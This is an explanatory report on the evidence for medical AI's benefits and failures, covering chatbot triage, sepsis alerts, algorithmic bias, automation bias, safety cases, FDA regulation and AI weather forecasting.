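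When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was no better than the control group. They were also no better at choosing what to do, such as waiting at home or calling an ambulance. Users often left out important details, and they could not tell the models' good suggestions from the bad ones. Two people who described a brain haemorrhage in similar words received opposite advice. The chatbots dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testing the models without human users could not have revealed the problem.

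Newer products have had trouble judging urgency too. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested OpenAI's consumer health service on 60 scenarios written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. The service underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies, for instance telling people with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. These were also written cases, so the study doesn't measure how many people the service has harmed.

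There is some evidence that chatbots can relieve mental distress. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot that researchers built for therapy, on 210 adults. Over four weeks, symptoms among users with depression fell by an average of 51%, a larger improvement than in people on a waiting list. A waiting list is easy to beat, since almost any sympathetic attention may help more than none. The researchers also monitored the conversations and could step in.

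General chatbots have far more users and no clinician overseeing the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people a week. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide had sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. The number of users in distress doesn't show how many a chatbot helps or harms, but even a small rate of bad replies would affect many people.

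### When most alarms are false

Some harm comes from false alarms, which can outnumber correct ones when a disease is rare. Suppose a program screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 2% of them have. It flags 80% of patients who are ill (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who are well (its specificity). Of the 20 patients who are ill, it flags 16 and misses four. Of the 980 who are well, it wrongly flags 98. It therefore raises 114 alarms, of which 16, or about 14%, are correct.

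In general, the share of alarms that are right is

prevalence × sensitivity ÷ [prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

When a disease is rare, healthy people outnumber sick people by so much that even a small error rate among the healthy can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
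|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Sensitivity rises to 100% | 20 | 98 | 17% |
| Specificity rises to 98.5% | 16 | 15 | 52% |
| Prevalence rises to 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% |

Even if the program never missed a case, its positive results would be hardly more believable. The same program would seem reliable on a ward where 20% of patients have the disease and nearly useless in a clinic where 2% do. In the Swedish trial, fewer than 1% of the women had cancer, but about 30% of recalls in the AI group led to a cancer diagnosis because specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, was 98.5%.

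False alarms lead to needless tests and worry for patients, and staff learn to ignore alarms. A well-known source of false alarms is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, supplied the system to hundreds of American hospitals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The system caught 33% of the sepsis cases. It raised alarms for 18% of all stays, and only 12% of its alarms were correct.

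Epic had reported much better results. A common measure is how often a model gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 50%. Epic reported 76% to 83%, while Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic later revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

Part of the problem was the timing of the model's predictions. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that Epic's model scored 87% on this measure for predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 53% for those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which is of little use to a doctor who wants a warning.

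Sepsis alerts can still be useful. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams and colleagues, 2022) examined a different system at five hospitals. After adjustment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts were confirmed by staff within three hours than among those whose alerts were not. But the study was not randomised, and staff who respond quickly to alerts may also give better care in other ways.

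### Predicting cost instead of illness

An algorithm can also predict accurately and still harm patients, if it predicts the wrong thing. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that offered extra help with complicated illnesses. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker people's care costs more. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the algorithm's scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one hospital.

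Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough for automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses. This gap arose because the algorithm had learned to treat lower spending as better health. The health system spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on an equally ill white one, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The researchers calculated that removing the gap would raise the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

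Clinicians checking one patient at a time would not have noticed the error, because each prediction of cost was reasonable. The researchers found it only by comparing groups on a measure of health that the algorithm had not used. When they worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as cost, the bias fell by 84%.

### Clinicians who rely on AI too much

The Kenyan officers often disregarded good advice, but other clinicians have accepted bad advice, as in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with written cases in Pakistan. The researchers gave 44 doctors a chatbot's suggestions for six cases and, for half of the doctors, planted errors in the suggestions for three of them. Those doctors averaged 73.3%,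 compared with 84.9% for the doctors given error-free suggestions. All 44 had taken a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

It is hard to correct both mistakes at once. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical could make them reject more good advice, and telling them to trust the tool could make them accept more bad advice. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, such as a reason they can check against the patient they are treating.

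Regular use of AI may also weaken the skills that reviewers need. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

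All 19 doctors were experienced, with over 2,000 colonoscopies each. The fall might mean they had come to depend on the highlights and searched less carefully without them. However, the researchers did not randomise the patients, and the centres became busier during the study, so tiredness or a different mix of patients could have contributed. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same worry about long-term use of AI Consult, which their trial was too short to examine. If doctors do lose skill this way, a hospital whose AI system breaks down could be worse off than one that never had such a system.

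### Recalls and injuries

Medical devices can also malfunction. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 950 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised. Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often because of wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall can mean a software update as well as removal from the market, and the fault may be in a part unrelated to the AI, such as a cable or battery. But so many early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that soon appeared in ordinary use.

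The most serious injury reports concern TruDi, a device that shows surgeons where their instruments are while they operate inside a patient's sinuses, close to the brain and major arteries. Its maker added AI in 2021. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries and misidentified body parts* (Reuters, 2026) found that the FDA had received only a handful of reports about the device before AI was added, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events by November 2025. Those reports described injuries to at least ten people. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the device misled their surgeons.

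The company that now owns TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the AI caused any injury. The FDA's reports cannot settle this, because anyone can file one, many are incomplete, hospitals fail to report many problems, and a device that more surgeons use will have more reports. The reports can show that something may be wrong, but nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them, or compare it with the rate in surgery without AI, unless they know how many operations used the tool.

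### Which uses have evidence of patient benefit

At least one trial has found that AI reduced deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin et al., 2024) tested a program in Taiwan that read recordings of the heart's electrical activity and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those whose doctors could receive alerts died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of the rest. The benefit was concentrated among patients the program had identified as high-risk. The alerts gave doctors new information about patients whom closer care could still help.

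Few other uses have evidence of this quality.

| Use | Evidence | Effect on patients' health |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts from heart recordings | Randomised trial | Fewer deaths within 90 days |
| Support for breast screening | Randomised trial | Earlier detection, but no clear fall in interval cancers |
| Therapy chatbot | Small randomised trial against a waiting list | Fewer symptoms over four weeks |
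| Advice to clinical officers | Randomised trial | No significant change in treatment failure |
| Sepsis alerts | Hospital studies without randomisation | Uncertain, and different for each product |
| Diagnosis of difficult cases | Simulated cases and stored records | Unknown |
| Symptom advice to the public | Experiments with invented symptoms | Unknown |

The programs with the broadest abilities and the most impressive scores are mostly in the lower half of the table, partly because developers release new models before trials of older ones are published. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled their first patient in April 2025 and published in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI had already released several stronger models than the one they tested. They describe their findings as a benchmark for that moment. A newer model might help patients more, but it might also make different mistakes, and a trial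 of the older model cannot show whether it does either.

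## What proof of safety does health care require?

Before a medical AI product goes on sale, regulators expect its maker to work out how it could hurt someone, reduce those dangers, and show that it performs well enough for a stated use. They do not usually demand a randomised trial. Hospitals also do their own checks, and both maker and hospital should keep monitoring the product once patients depend on it. Engineers call this work safety assurance, which means producing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given use.

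The Paige Prostate Suite, a set of programs that helps pathologists find cancer in prostate biopsies, has gone through all these stages in English hospitals, and researchers have published much of what happened.

### From design to approval

Pathologists diagnose prostate cancer by examining thin slices of tissue on slides. Paige's software labels each scanned slide as suspicious or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the spot most likely to contain cancer and fades out the tissue it classes as harmless. A second program then grades the tumour, which helps doctors choose between treating it and monitoring it.

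Device makers manage risk by following an international standard, ISO 14971. They list the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of the harm each could cause, add safeguards (called risk controls) and estimate again. The product can go ahead if the remaining risk is acceptable given the benefits. The maker then revises the analysis as reports arrive from users. The standard ranks a safer design above a warning in the manual, but a safer design is hard to achieve with a program that learned from examples, because nobody can fully inspect how it reaches an answer. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main controls on Paige's model itself are therefore the maker's tests.

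In clinical evaluation, the maker shows that the output is accurate and helps the people who will use it. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* summarises Paige's validation study of its software, in which 18 pathologists read 610 biopsies. They caught 88.7% of cancers without the software and 96.6% with it.

A regulator then reviews the evidence. In the United States, a maker can show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, ask the FDA to classify a new kind of device with low or moderate risk, or submit the fuller evidence that the riskiest devices need. The FDA authorised Paige's detection program only as a second reader, meaning the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before seeing the program's output. European and British approvals also allow pathologists to see the output while they work. Those approvals also cover the grading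 program, which the FDA has not authorised.

EU law has one regulation for medical devices and another for tests on samples such as blood or tissue. Makers of all but the lowest-risk products need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to audit device makers and check their technical files. Makers must have clinical evidence before they sell a product, keep collecting it afterwards, and report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The AI Act adds duties for many of the same products.

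### What the hospital has to check

An approved product can still go wrong in a particular hospital. England has one safety standard for companies that make health software (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that install it (DCB0160). Both require a log of hazards and their controls, monitoring after installation, and a safety case, according to *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

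Jia and colleagues prepared one for Paige at one of three National Health Service (NHS) sites that were trying it out. They first mapped every step from the biopsy to the diagnosis. A team of clinicians, AI specialists and safety engineers then went through each flow of information and asked what would happen if it went missing, appeared when nobody had asked for it, came early or late, or was wrong. They found eight hazards and rated each one.

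| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses cancer on a slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Software reports cancer on a harmless slide | Low | Significant | Moderate |
| Marker points to harmless tissue on a cancerous slide | Low | Negligible | Minor |
| Map shows only part of the tumour | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Map shows the tumour and some harmless tissue | Medium | Minor | Moderate |
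| Map shows only harmless tissue on a cancerous slide | Low | Minor | Minor |
| Grade differs from the pathologist's | Medium | Moderate | Moderate |
| Result comes late | Low | Negligible | Minor |

"Significant" here means death or permanent harm. The team rated a late result as negligible because pathologists can simply work without the software.

The exercise also uncovered a danger that came from the hospital's own arrangements. To keep patients' identities from Paige, the hospital's computers removed them before sending the slides and matched the results to patients afterwards, which meant that a result could end up with the wrong patient. To prevent that, the hospital's IT specialists created a unique link for each patient. The three sites all connected the software differently, so the maker could hardly have tested for every such problem in advance.

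### A safety case step by step

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and railways, defence and other industries later adopted them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result or another fact that people can trust. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A safety case also needs a context, which defines where and for whom the claim should hold.

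For example, someone might cite the 610 biopsies as evidence that Paige rarely misses cancer. They would also have to explain why those biopsies resemble the ones this hospital will scan. If the hospital prepares its slides differently, those biopsies are weaker evidence.

The Paige safety case divides a broad claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to test. The branch for missed cancers looks like this.

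| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | One NHS hospital, with its own workflow and risk ratings |
| Main claim | Sufficient controls are in place for the risks of using Paige |
| Argument | The main claim holds if the hospital controls every hazard on the list |
| Smaller claim | The hospital controls the risk that the software misses cancer |
| Argument | A miss has two possible causes, so the hospital must control both |
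| Claim about the first cause | Testing, instructions, training and extra laboratory stains control the model's own errors |
| Claim about the second cause | The unique link prevents results from going to the wrong patient |
| Evidence | Data and evaluations from the wider study and the hospital's safety team |

Setting the argument out this way makes it easier to challenge. A reader who thinks of a ninth hazard can show that the first argument is incomplete, and one who doubts that training changes how pathologists work can dispute that specific claim.

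### Where the Paige argument is weakest

Jia and colleagues published the outline of a safety case, without the supporting evidence. They marked all the lowest-level claims "to be developed" and left local teams to supply the data. The outline could not on its own justify using the software.

The ratings are also judgements, because the team had too little data to calculate how often each hazard occurs. Some are debatable. For example, the team rated a missed cancer as a moderate risk, which its scale describes as one where "non-serious injury" is possible, but a missed cancer can kill.

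The argument's most serious weakness is its heavy reliance on the pathologist. Pathologists are instructed to make the final decision and trained to know which errors to expect, but both safeguards work only if they notice when the software is wrong. Jia and colleagues write that clinicians are highly effective at preventing harm, but they did not measure how often pathologists caught Paige's errors, and they list this as a limitation. In an earlier study, a pathologist correctly identified cancer on a slide, then changed the answer to benign because the software's marker pointed to harmless tissue. Paige has since added the map of suspicious areas, which makes this mistake less likely. The team rated the hazard as negligible based on a short period of use, and said it would have to raise the rating if pathologists stopped searching the rest of the slide.

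Results from the three sites support some of these doubts. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospitals introduced the software in phases. They first recorded their usual practice. In the second phase, pathologists wrote a diagnosis before looking at the software's output, and in the last phase they could look whenever they liked. Seeing the output in the second phase led pathologists to change their report in 21 of 386 cases, and five of the changes could have affected the patient's care. These changes are good evidence that the software helps some patients.

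But one of those 21 cases shows how the software can affect pathologists before they see its output. The pathologist had noticed a tiny suspicious area, thought it was probably harmless, and considered ordering an extra stain to check. Instead, the pathologist planned to report the case as benign, knowing that the software would read it next. The software flagged the area, which turned out to be cancer. If it had missed the area, the patient might have been worse off than with a pathologist working alone.

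Pathologists also ordered fewer of these stains once they could consult the software freely. The odds that they ordered one for a given case fell by at least half at every site. Browning and colleagues count this as less unnecessary testing, and they may be right. But the safety case lists the same stains as a safeguard against missed cancers and false alarms, so a hospital would need to show that pathologists are skipping only the stains they do not need.

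The study could not fully settle this because it compared the software's results with the final diagnosis, which pathologists had reached with the software's help. If both the pathologists and the software missed a cancer, the software's result would have counted as correct.

Two of the seven people who wrote the safety case worked for Paige. Their knowledge of the product was useful, but someone without a stake in it should review the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Jia and colleagues themselves want regulators to add a second stage of review that examines how each hospital will use a product.

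### How many cases show that a failure is rare?

Suppose a hospital wants to know that a dangerous failure happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough cases that a clean record would be at most 5% likely if the rate really were *p*:

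(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is why the Kenyan trial could not rule out rare injuries. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
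| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Pathologists at the three NHS sites used Paige in 1,049 cases. Even if the software had caused no serious harm in any of them, that could only rule out a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 350 cases. The 1,049 cases included at least 8,500 slides, but counting slides instead would exaggerate the evidence. Slides from one patient come from the same prostate and usually the same laboratory and scanner, so an error on one makes an error on another more likely. Someone also has to establish the right answer in every case, because unnoticed failures would be counted as successes.

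This calculation assumes that the software stays the same. If a company replaces its model every six months, a hospital that wanted fresh proof each time would need 30,000 checked cases per model, or 60,000 a year. That is more than the number of prostate cancers that doctors diagnose in Britain each year, which is about 52,000. The company can reuse some evidence from the old model, but only if it can show that the new one behaves similarly.

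Testing safeguards separately can reduce the number of cases needed. If the model misses 1 cancer in 100 and the pathologist overlooks 1 in 100 of those, both will miss 1 in 10,000. Testers could check the first figure with about 300 cancers, and the second with about 300 that the model had missed. But this works only if the pathologist is just as alert when the model is wrong, and the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives reason to doubt that. If pathologists overlooked half of the model's misses, the combined rate would be 1 in 200.

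Aircraft makers face the same arithmetic and do not rely on test flights alone. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development. Engineers can test a part, calculate its strength and add a spare. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers have less evidence of this kind from the design process, because they train a model and then discover what it can do. Medical AI therefore depends more on testing, which is least informative about rare harms.

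### Updates and monitoring

Paige does not change a version of its algorithm after releasing it, so every hospital with that version has the same model. Other makers want to update more often without a new review each time. The FDA allows this through a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

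Such a plan suits a company that expects to retrain a scan reader on images from new scanners. It is less useful when nobody can predict what the next version will do. Most makers of AI devices do not use one, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, which describes a study of devices from 2023 to 2025.

Distribution shift can also make software worse when nobody has changed it. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) note that a model's accuracy can fall while the computer running it appears to be working normally. They reviewed 44 studies of ways to keep AI systems accountable in use and found that few had tested their methods in realistic conditions. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* gives British hospitals practical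 advice on what to watch for. Its examples include the misdiagnosis of children by a tool used outside its intended purpose and the effect of a software or scanner update.

Hospitals and device makers also have to report injuries, but AI errors are easy to overlook. A nurse may notice when an infusion pump breaks, but a cancer that both the software and the pathologist missed may be discovered years later, and by then nobody may connect it with the software. Regular audits of ordinary cases can catch errors that incident reports would miss. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use (Malek, 2025, *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*).

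### Why language models are harder to check

Paige takes one kind of image and produces a few kinds of output, so testers can collect slides like those it will be used on. A chatbot's users can ask it anything in any words, so testers have no complete set of questions from which to draw a fair sample. The chatbot may also give different answers to the same question. Gigiu points out that England's standards assume that software always gives the same output for the same input.

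Many companies also build medical products on another company's model. Lee and colleagues note that the supplier may update that model in ways the product's owner can't control. Even a careful safety case could then cover a version of the software that the hospital no longer runs.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on these problems, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI, which includes language models, produces new content such as text. The FDA asked 26 questions in the paper and set no rules. Comments closed in October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the agency received more than 500, which gave conflicting advice. As of late 2026, the United States has no settled method for reviewing medical language models.

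One idea is to judge risk on two scales. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that one scale covers what the product does, from giving information to acting by itself, and the other covers how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. Another idea is to test a model somewhat as medical schools test doctors. The model would first take tests of its medical knowledge, communication and safe behaviour. The maker would then confirm that it works in realistic conditions, for example by running it on live cases without letting its output affect care, having it talk to actors playing patients, or conducting a clinical trial.

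The comparison with doctors has limits. The chatbots that Bean and colleagues tested did far better alone than when members of the public used them, so a lot depends on how demanding the second stage is. A chatbot can also change much more suddenly than a qualified doctor, because its supplier can update the model overnight.

Conversations are also hard to assess because a patient may begin by asking what a blood test measures and end by asking whether to stop taking a drug. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering how to assess risk over a whole conversation, and whether telling users to talk to their doctor makes advice any less directive. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That could work for frequent errors that staff can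 see and correct, but it would mean discovering rare, serious errors through injuries to patients.

The FDA also asks about files on the underlying models, according to Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). Such a file lets a model's developer give the agency confidential technical details without revealing them to every company that builds on the model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that device makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

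Researchers have proposed changes to the safety case. Lee and colleagues would connect it to live measurements, so that it is updated when the model changes. They would also compare the AI with the practice it replaces when experts cannot agree on a right answer. Gigiu would add explanations of a model's outputs to the hazard log and safety case, which might help reviewers spot a model that relies on the wrong information. However, Gigiu illustrates the idea only with a simulated sepsis warning system, and a simulation cannot show that the explanations prevent errors in a hospital.

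### Products outside device review

Whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. A 2016 US law excludes software for hospital administration, patient records and healthy living, along with some software that advises clinicians. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the last exclusion.

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) sets out the four conditions that such software must meet. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart recordings. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and published guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision and let that professional check the basis for its advice. Paige fails the first condition because it analyses images.

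Under the January guidance, the FDA also does not review some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Small changes can put a product back under review.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours |
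| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection |
| Summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis | Analyses the scan itself |

The 24-hour prediction stays under review because a clinician in a hurry has less time to question it. For the same reason, the FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices. But the experiment in Pakistan by Qazi and colleagues suggested that doctors can accept bad advice even when they are not in a hurry. The fourth condition requires that clinicians be able to check the advice, but it doesn't require evidence that they do.

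The FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products at the same time. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will not focus on some products that take measurements such as blood pressure and blood glucose. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that makers of these products must avoid features that suggest a diagnosis or medical treatment, and that the guidance does not specify how much validation is enough. A wristband that reads too low could still reassure someone who needs treatment, whatever its maker says it is for.

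General chatbots can similarly stay outside device review. OpenAI says its health service is not for diagnosis or treatment, though people describe their symptoms to it and ask what to do. After the August paper, MedTech Dive reported that consumer AI tools were multiplying while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

Businesses complain that the rules hold back useful tools. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly designed regulatory system could delay patients' access, discourage investment and give other countries the lead. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the FDA's earlier policy on software that advises clinicians, including the chairman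 of the Senate's health committee, thought it imposed conditions that the law did not require. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the EU's medical device regulations.

Delaying a tool that works can lead to deaths. In the Taiwanese trial, alerts from heart recordings lowered the death rate by about 0.7 percentage points. If the alerts worked as well at another hospital, a delay affecting 10,000 similar patients would lead to about 70 avoidable deaths. But without the trial, a hospital could not have known whether these alerts worked better than Epic's sepsis warnings, which missed most cases.

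The FDA has moved some way towards the critics. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that its commissioner at the time said the January changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". They found it unusual that the agency made such changes without asking for public comment. The day after the changes, the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as JD Supra's *Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports. But Covington judges that the FDA kept its overall approach to software that advises clinicians.

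The opposite complaint is that the rules miss the riskiest products. Paige needed approval to help specialists, who have their own training and can order further tests. OpenAI's health service, which often underestimated emergencies in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, advises people who may have nobody else to ask. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* (2026) similarly says that a professional is better placed than a patient to recognise a questionable answer.

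Both complaints can be right, because the legal boundary depends on a product's stated purpose and the data it uses, which don't reliably show how many people it could hurt. The FDA's two scales would measure danger more directly, but the discussion paper covers only products that already count as devices, and the Chamber wants the agency to keep that limit. The current boundary gives companies a reason to be vague about what their products are for. A company that tests its chatbot for diagnosis and advertises the result takes on the full cost of device review, while a competitor that tells users not to rely on its chatbot for diagnosis may avoid that cost, even if people use both chatbots for diagnosis.

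## How has AI performed in environmental work, and where has it failed?

Weather forecasting is the environmental use of AI with the most evidence behind it. Suleyman also hopes AI will help invent better batteries and make fusion work. AI does four jobs in this field: forecasting, monitoring (finding methane leaks, for instance), design (proposing new materials) and control (running a cooling plant). A person decides how to act on a forecast or a leak alert, but a controller may adjust the equipment directly.

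### How a learned weather model works

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for how heat, moisture and wind will change in each part of it. The best-known ones take hours on powerful supercomputers (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*). A learned model is instead trained to predict the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours after a given moment, without solving these equations, and the training procedure adjusts it to reduce the error. It can then produce a forecast in minutes by predicting the next step from today's weather and using each prediction as the starting point for the next, up to two weeks ahead.

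AI weather models still depend on physics-based models. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They also need an accurate estimate of the current atmosphere, which weather services generally produce with a physics-based model too. A service that switched off its physics-based models would therefore lose the starting point for most of its AI forecasts.

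### What weather services have measured

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, began issuing forecasts from a machine-learning model called AIFS in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts. If 10 of the 51 show a storm reaching a city, forecasters can treat the chance as roughly one in five. ECMWF (2025) reported gains of up to 20% over physics-based models on some measures and said the AI ensemble used about 1,000 times less energy to run.

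After a year of operation, AIFS's advantage was smaller but broad. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reported that AIFS's errors were 5% to 15% lower than those of the centre's physics model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain, that meant up to one extra day of useful forecast. But AIFS used a coarser grid, with points 31 km apart instead of 9 km, and it underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones (which Americans call hurricanes).

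The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) launched its own AI weather models in December 2025. According to NOAA (2025), the main one uses 0.3% of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. NOAA also combined 31 forecasts from a physics ensemble with 31 from an AI ensemble. The combined ensemble outperformed either ensemble alone on most measures, presumably because the two kinds of model make different mistakes. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*, found that both the main AI model and the combined ensemble predicted cyclones' paths better than the physics models but predicted their intensity worse. NOAA changed the training method in July 2026 to improve intensity and rainfall forecasts, according to the National Weather Service's *Implementation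 of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026).

### Two hurricane seasons

Hurricane forecasts are a public test of these models because the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes a forecast every six hours and later checks it against the storm's actual path. NHC forecasters first used AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in the 2025 season. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the NHC's official results for that year. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures for the next season, compiled by James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief.

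| Season | Path of the storm | Strength of the storm |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, Atlantic | DeepMind slightly better than the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours ahead | About level, with the official forecast ahead at 12 and 96 hours |
| 2025, eastern Pacific | DeepMind better from 48 to 120 hours ahead | Official forecast among the best throughout; DeepMind behind specialised hurricane models at longer range |
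| 2026 to 6 September, Atlantic and Pacific | DeepMind up to 30% better at five days | About level |

Early reports made the gap in 2025 look larger. Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, cited a preliminary average error of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind's five-day Atlantic forecasts, against 360 for the main American physics model. But the American model was among the least accurate of the season. The official forecasts had an average error of 162 nautical miles at five days, over a slightly larger set of storms.

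The official forecasters had access to the DeepMind model, so these results don't compare people working without AI against machines. The model influenced their best-known forecast of 2025, for Hurricane Melissa. About three days before Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 storm, the model made forecasters unusually confident that the storm would strengthen quickly, according to Freedman. The NHC predicted that Melissa would reach Category 5 when it had only just become a Category 1 hurricane, a forecast the centre had never made before for a storm at that stage. The centre's science officer and a Google DeepMind representative both warned against judging a model by one storm.

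A storm's rapid strengthening, by at least 30 knots in 24 hours, is the hardest thing to predict. In the Atlantic from 2023 to 2025, official forecasts correctly predicted more cases than the computer models that Cangialosi and colleagues compared them with. DeepMind's model was available for only part of 2025, so this comparison is a weak test of it.

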